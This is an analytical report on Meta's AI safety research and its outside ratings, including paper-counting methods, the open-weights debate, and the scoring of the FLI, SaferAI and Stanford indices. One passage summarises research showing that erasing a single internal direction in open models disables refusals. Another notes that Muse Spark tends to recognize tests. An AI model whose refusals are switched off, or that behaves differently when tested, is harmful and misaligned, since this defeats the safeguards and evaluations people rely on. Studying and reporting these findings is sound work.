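No known published count covers Meta's safety research in 2025 and 2026 under a broad definition. A small team could make one from arXiv, the website where AI researchers usually post their papers. The team could collect every paper from January 2025 to September 2026 that mentions terms such as "alignment," "jailbreak" or "interpretability" in its title or abstract, using the same terms for all four companies.

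The team would have to get authors' employers from the papers, because authors don't have to list their employers on the site. It would also need a rule for crediting papers that Meta wrote with other institutions. Suppose a paper has ten authors, four of them at Meta, and the first author is a student at Berkeley. Meta gets no credit if only the first author counts, 0.4 of a paper if credit is divided equally among the authors, and a whole paper if any author counts. Meta often works with universities, so the team should publish all three totals.

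Two people could then independently label each paper under both the narrow and broad definitions. They should publish their disagreements along with the list. Delaney and colleagues had to correct their first version after faulty code dropped relevant papers, so the team should also check that its search finds relevant papers it already knows about.

A second, independent list can show roughly how many papers the search missed. If the search finds 12 of Meta's papers, including six of the nine on the second list, it caught two-thirds of that list. If it caught the same share of all Meta's papers, the real total would be about 18 (12 divided by two-thirds). The total may well be higher, because famous papers are likely to be on both lists and obscure ones on neither.

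Blog posts need a separate count because a search of arXiv would miss them, including Meta's Rule of Two and the posts on Anthropic's separate alignment blog. A commenter told Finke that he had missed many of the Anthropic posts. To check only peer-reviewed work, the team could start from *Whose Safety?* (2026), which covers 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. It sorts them by conference and year, so someone would have to add each author's employer.

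### Open weights as a substitute

The best defense of Meta's record is that, by releasing model weights, it gave other people the means to do safety research. Someone with the weights can look inside the model, change it and repeat the same experiment many times without the developer's permission, while someone who uses a closed model through a website can see only its answers.

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) shows what this makes possible. Researchers outside Meta compared the internal activity of 13 open chat models, including versions of Llama, as the models read harmful and harmless requests. They found a single pattern that largely controlled refusal. Erasing it made the models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

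Outsiders couldn't have done that experiment on a model they could reach only through a chat window. Researchers learned from it how shallow some safety training is, but it also gave anyone with the weights a cheap way to switch off refusals. The research that open weights make possible has to be weighed against the misuse they allow.

Delaney and colleagues note that universities are well placed to do interpretability research, partly because it doesn't require the largest models. This offers some support for Meta's side, since a good open model may lead to more of this research than a few extra papers from Meta would.

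The Future of Life Institute also accepts the argument for some companies. When it assessed support for outside researchers, it credited Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral with "de facto deep access" because they release weights. For Meta, it mentioned only the early access that outside evaluators had to Muse Spark. That seems inconsistent, since researchers could still use the Llama models they had downloaded.

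But outsiders with a copy of Llama can't study how it behaved during training or how millions of people use Meta AI, as Meta could. Researchers can also use open models from other companies, so they might have done much of the same work without Llama. To measure Meta's contribution, someone could count how many safety papers each year run experiments on Llama and how many use only other models, but no such count is known.

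The defense weakened in April 2026, when Meta withheld the weights of Muse Spark. Since August, researchers have been able to examine the smaller Muse Glimmer instead. The two models may share some faults, but Glimmer could lack problems that appear only in more capable models, possibly including Muse Spark's tendency to recognize tests.

To make up for the change, Meta could fund outside research or publish more of its own. The institute found no Meta program of grants or mentoring for safety researchers. OpenAI had committed $7.5 million to a fund for independent alignment research, and Anthropic offered four-month fellowships with funding and mentors. Meta published three papers in the first five months of 2026, a faster pace than in 2025, but Muse Spark had been out for less than two of those months, and research usually takes longer than that.

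### Work that stays inside the company

Meta may also do safety research that it doesn't publish. Delaney and colleagues say a company might hold work back because it could help competitors build better models, because it could show attackers what they have to get around, or because nobody wants to spend weeks writing a paper. Meta does have some unpublished work, since it withholds details of the systems that monitor Muse Spark for dangerous use.

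Other companies have the same reasons for secrecy, though. If Anthropic published only half of its safety papers, it would have written 92. Meta would have written as many only if it published about one in ten. That is possible, but there is no public evidence that Meta is that much more secretive about safety than Anthropic.

Strauss and colleagues found some signs that the leading institutions published less AI research in 2024 than in 2023, with an especially steep fall at Google DeepMind, but they left Meta out of that comparison. A commenter on Finke's post argued that public data can't show what share of work on frontier models goes to safety because companies publish so little of that work, which would make even a perfect count of papers a poor measure of effort.

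It would still measure what other people can use. An unpublished method may make Muse safer, but a researcher at another company can't check it for mistakes or apply it to a different model.

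## How outside ratings score Meta against other developers

Several outside groups score AI companies on their policies, tests and disclosures, and their ratings of Meta differ. The Future of Life Institute gave Meta a D+ in the July 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index, which put it fourth of nine companies but far behind the top three. SaferAI, a French nonprofit that studies how AI companies manage risk, ranked Meta fourth of twelve in 2025, just ahead of Google DeepMind. That same year, Stanford University researchers who rate openness cut Meta's score by almost half.

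### Safety scores since 2024

The AI Safety Index uses American grade points, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+. SaferAI uses percentages, so the two sets of scores can't be compared directly.

| Date | Rating | Meta | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | AI Safety Index | 0.65 (6th of 6) | 2.13 | 1.32 | 1.55 | 0.75 |
| July 2025 | AI Safety Index | 1.06 (5th of 7) | 2.64 | 2.10 | 1.76 | 1.23 |
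| December 2025 | AI Safety Index | 1.10 (6th of 8) | 2.67 | 2.31 | 2.08 | 1.17 |
| December 2025 | SaferAI | 21% (4th of 12) | 34% | 33% | 20% | 16% |
| July 2026 | AI Safety Index | 1.32 (4th of 9) | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 | 0.65 |

The first row comes from Tom's Guide's *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard*, which reprinted the institute's table.

Meta doubled its index score in less than two years. More than half of the gain came between the first two editions, when Meta published its first policy on catastrophic risk. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute raised Meta's grade for safety frameworks from F to D+ and its grade for sharing information from F to D.

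Meta rose from sixth place in December to fourth in July 2026 because xAI and the Chinese company Z.ai, which had been ahead of it, both lost points. Meta would have come fourth even with its old score of 1.10, since Z.ai, in fifth place, scored only 0.88.

### How the Future of Life Institute grades companies

The institute's staff collect evidence on 37 indicators in six domains. The indicators include tests for dangerous abilities, results on public safety benchmarks, and protection for whistleblowers. A panel of seven outside experts then grades the companies. Most of the panelists are professors, including Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI.

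Each expert grades only some of the domains and decides how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averages the experts' grades within each domain, then averages the six domains to get the overall grade. The domains count equally, although one has ten indicators and three have four. If experts weighted the indicators evenly, each indicator in a four-indicator domain would make up about 4% of the overall grade, and each in the ten-indicator domain less than 2%.

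Most of the evidence is public, but the institute also sends companies a survey. The 2026 survey had 35 questions, almost half of them about whistleblowing. Meta, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Z.ai answered it. xAI didn't, though it had answered the previous one.

The experts credited Meta with running more internal and external tests and with strong work on threat scenarios, but criticized it for not testing whether its model could manipulate people. One expert thought Meta's whistleblowing record was "brought down by actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement," a contract that forbids someone from criticizing the company.

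The Future of Life Institute recommended three changes: stronger protection for whistleblowers, measurable risk thresholds, and audits of whether Meta follows its framework.

### Meta's 2026 grade worked through

The domain grades make the overall grade easier to interpret. The second column shows the grades the Future of Life Institute gave Meta in December 2025.

| Domain | December 2025 | July 2026 | Points for the 2026 letter |
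|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | D | D+ | 1.3 |
| Current harms | D+ | D- | 0.7 |
| Safety frameworks | D+ | C- | 1.7 |
| Existential safety | F | F | 0 |
| Governance and accountability | D | D+ | 1.3 |
| Information sharing | D- | D+ | 1.3 |

The points for 2026 add up to 6.3, and dividing by six gives 1.05, which would be a D. The published score is 1.32, a D+.

The difference comes from rounding. The institute averages the experts' numbers and then assigns letters, apparently by rounding down. For example, xAI got an F for a score of 0.65, which is much closer to a D- (0.7) than to an F (0). A D+ can therefore stand for anything from 1.3 to just under 1.7. If all six of Meta's domain scores were at the top of their ranges, the overall score would be about 1.47, so 1.32 is possible.

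Improving in one domain would have a limited effect on Meta's overall score. If Meta raised its current harms grade from a D- to a C, matching OpenAI, its score in that domain would rise by 1.3 points. Its overall score would rise by a sixth of that, or 0.22, to 1.54, which is still a D+. To reach an overall C- through one domain alone, Meta would need about 2.3 more points there. In information sharing, it would have to go from a D+ to at least a B+, the highest grade any company received in that domain.

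A small drop in the score would lower the grade. If four experts graded a domain and one of them gave Meta a D instead of a C-, the domain score would fall by 0.175 and the overall score to 1.29, which is a D. Meta's rise from D to D+ may therefore have depended on one person's opinion, although the 0.22 increase in its score is harder to attribute to a single grader.

Meta's grade for current harms may have fallen because the institute began to count safety incidents more fully, not because Meta's conduct got worse in the first half of 2026. The institute added two indicators to that domain in 2026, one for major safety incidents and one for military use of AI. An expert called Meta "notorious for kids' safety issues" and cited a $375 million jury finding and the incidents with sexual companion chatbots. But Reuters had already reported on Meta's chatbot standards in August 2025, before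 the December edition.

### SaferAI's ratings of risk management

SaferAI rates only the companies' safety frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) explain the method and scores in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. They compare each framework with 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention, 50% for a moderately detailed commitment with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary one. Tentative wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than a firm "we will."

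The criteria fall into four groups of equal weight. Meta scored 23% for identifying risks, 27% for analyzing them, 20% for treating them and 15% for governance, for an average of 21%. The median company scored 18%. These low scores partly reflect the standard SaferAI chose. A company that copied its rivals' best practice on every criterion would score only 51%.

Meta did best on risk modeling, where its framework was most specific. It scored 41%, more than any other company, because it published concrete threat scenarios and promised to map the causal steps leading to each catastrophe. Its governance score was below the median of 20% and far below Anthropic's 49%.

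Meta's one-point lead over Google DeepMind is too small to mean much. If the scorers had marked Meta one step lower, from 50% to 25%, on three criteria of average weight, Google DeepMind would have scored higher.

SaferAI's first ratings date from October 2024. It found risk management inadequate at companies including Meta, OpenAI and xAI (Chow, *Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Says*, 2024). Meta's score then rose from 14% to 22% by July 2025 (MLex, *AI companies' risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find*, 2025). Google DeepMind's score was twice Meta's in 2024, but Meta later overtook it (Semafor, *AI risk management practices are severely lacking*, 2025).

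Part of that change probably came from new scoring rules. Stelling and colleagues explain that SaferAI first looked at all of a company's public documents, including research papers and reports on individual models, but from 2025 counted only the framework. Semafor nonetheless describes the two rounds as the same analysis. The narrower scope would help Meta against Google DeepMind, which publishes far more safety research. Meta had also improved its documents, since it had no framework in October 2024. It isn't possible to separate the two effects from the published scores.

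AI Lab Watch, Zach Stein-Perlman's website, uses broader criteria. It scored Google DeepMind at 20% and Meta at 5%, according to Stelling and colleagues. But Stein-Perlman last updated the site in September 2025, before Meta had released any Muse model, so the score is weak evidence about the company today.

### Stanford's transparency index

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much companies disclose about their main models. Its 100 indicators cover topics such as training data, computing power, risks and how people use the model. Many have little to do with safety, but outsiders often need this kind of information to check a safety claim.

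Stanford's 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index rated ten companies, and the best scored between 47 and 54, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Meta ranked first that year among the six companies Stanford has rated in every edition. By December 2025 it had fallen to the bottom two of the six, along with OpenAI, while Anthropic had risen to the top two, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

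The page puts Meta's loss since 2024 at 29 points. AlgeriaTech's *The Most Capable Models Are Now the Most Opaque* reports that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31. Meta therefore went from slightly above the 2024 average of 58 to well below the 2025 average of 40 reported in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). xAI scored lower still, at 14.

Stanford also replaced some of the test's indicators and made others stricter, so a company that disclosed the same amount as before could lose points. But every company faced the new indicators. Of the nine that Stanford rated in both years, two gained points and four lost fewer than ten. OpenAI lost 14, and only Mistral lost more than Meta. Stricter indicators can't easily explain why Meta fell about three times as far as most of its rivals.

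Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists Meta among seven companies that submitted their own reports, so a failure to answer questions can't explain Meta's score. Stanford's team had to write the reports for Anthropic and xAI.

Meta's report covered Llama 4, for which the company had published no technical paper. Meta could still have avoided losing many points for this, because Stanford lets companies disclose new information in their reports. Any gaps left after a company has gone through the indicators one by one are more likely to be deliberate.

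The result also shows that open weights do not amount to full disclosure. The five open developers scored better on average than the eight closed ones, but Meta was in the bottom half of all 13.

Stanford does not appear to have published a later edition, so it hasn't yet rated the Muse models. Meta might gain points for disclosing risks in the long safety reports on them and lose some for keeping the weights private.

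### Objections to the ratings

Ratings based on companies' documents don't count safety measures that the documents leave out. If two companies each have an officer who can stop a launch, but only one mentions the officer in its framework, SaferAI will give the other no credit for having one. Google DeepMind complained to Time in 2025 that SaferAI's report left out some of its safety work.

Stelling and colleagues accept that a company with good practices but little detail in its documents could score below one with worse practices and more detailed documents. They respond that they chose practices companies ought to describe in public. They left out other documents because a framework is a continuing commitment, while a research paper may describe something a company tried once, and because counting everything would favor companies that publish a lot.

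That is a good defense if the purpose is to hold companies to account, because outsiders can't rely on an officer they don't know about. It is less helpful for estimating how safe a model is. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it is hard to tell poor disclosure from poor practice. For example, it doesn't grade how well companies protect their models' weights from theft, because they rarely reveal what they spend on it. The survey fills some gaps, but companies can decline to answer.

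Ratings can also give a company credit for promises it doesn't keep. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which promised in its framework to share test results and then released Grok 4 without a model card. SaferAI takes frameworks at face value, and the institute has to assume that official reports are true.

Both groups acknowledge this and suggest outside audits as the remedy. California's law on frontier AI might also help, because it allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework. But it isn't yet clear what counts as a violation, and $1 million is a small sum for Meta. A promise that can't be checked deserves some credit, because employees can quote it to their managers, but less than a record of compliance.

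An average can also hide disagreement among the experts. If two graders give a company a C and two give it an F, the average is a D, the same as if all four had given it a D. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell these cases apart.

Ratings seem to depend heavily on the raters' judgement. The institute's domain on safety frameworks uses SaferAI's categories and some of its evidence, but the institute's experts do their own scoring. In December 2025 they gave Google DeepMind's framework a C+ and Meta's a D+, whereas SaferAI had put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues attribute such differences to the broader range of evidence in other ratings. That makes sense for the overall grades, but it is a weaker explanation here because both groups were judging mainly the same documents.

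SaferAI's scores for Meta have also changed. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025) published scores on SaferAI's criteria that gave Meta 33% for identifying risks, the highest of five companies. The later paper gave it 23%. Meta isn't known to have replaced its framework in between, so the scorers probably became stricter or read the text differently. Meta's overall score fell by only one point because its scores in other areas rose.

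SaferAI answers the charge of subjectivity by publishing its reasoning. It gives a score, supporting quotes and suggestions for improvement for each of 780 combinations of company and criterion, and several researchers check the scores for consistency. Because the reasoning is public, Meta could dispute a particular judgement, which it can't do with a confidential grade. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research center that compared companies' policies with 42 recommended practices, went further by publishing its spreadsheet so that readers could enter their own scores and see the effect.

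The institute, by contrast, uses reviewers from outside its staff and lets them decide the weighting, which partly protects the grades from its own views. This matters because two of the ten indicators for information sharing are slightly awkward measures of it. One is whether a company answered the institute's survey. The other is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company could share a great deal of information and still reject that policy. The reviewers can ignore this indicator, but outsiders don't know whether they do.

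SaferAI also has a possible conflict of interest. It helped the technology company G42 write its framework, then ranked G42 third, ahead of Meta. SaferAI discloses this in the paper and publishes its reasoning, so readers can check whether the rating was too generous.

The ratings aren't independent. The institute uses SaferAI's categories and evidence, as well as AI Lab Watch's list of safety research. If the institute and AI Lab Watch both mark Meta down for publishing little safety research, that may be one finding counted twice.

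### Ratings before and after the April 2026 framework

Almost all these ratings predate Meta's Advanced AI Scaling Framework of April 2026. That includes every edition of Stanford's index, AI Lab Watch's last update, the first three editions of the AI Safety Index and SaferAI's 21% rating. According to the Future of Life Institute, SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so the 21% may be out of date.

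The July 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index is the only one in the table that takes the new framework into account. Meta's grade for safety frameworks rose one step, from D+ to C-. The institute praised the extra detail on identifying risks. It advised Google DeepMind, but not Meta, to establish clear decision-making authority. Naming two responsible officers may have helped Meta avoid that advice.

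The experts also found weaknesses. One wrote that the framework "narrows what counts as in-scope risk," and another comment was that the board has no power over releases. They thought Meta, like Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had retreated from its earlier commitment to pause. The complaint that Meta's thresholds are "undisclosed" is a little harsh, since the framework gives illustrative test scores.

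A higher grade doesn't necessarily mean that the experts approved of a company's latest changes. One expert said Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board," yet Anthropic's grade in this domain went up from C+ to B-. Other experts may have disagreed, or the rest of its framework may have outweighed the retreat. The panel also gained a member in 2026, which could explain some of the changes in grades.

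The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, so its grade for Meta doesn't reflect the July report on Muse Spark 1.1, the break-in Meta disclosed in August or the September launch of the Muse agent. The grade also predates the White House accord, under which Meta agreed to the kind of outside audit the institute had recommended. The index comes out twice a year, and the next edition should cover all of these.

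Readers could learn little about who can stop a release even from a rating that took all this into account. The Future of Life Institute (2025) published the weights and scores for SaferAI's governance criteria in July 2025. Meta scored 75%, the same as Anthropic, for having defined rules on whether to go ahead with a model. It scored 10% for naming the people responsible for each risk and 0% for having an executive risk officer with enough resources.

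The April framework could raise both of the low scores, because it names two officers and promises resources to the director. But the criterion on responsible people makes up about 1.6% of the total, and the one on a risk officer about 0.9%. If Meta scored 75% on both, its total would rise by less than two percentage points. As worded, neither criterion covers whether the officer can overrule the executive who wants to launch the model.
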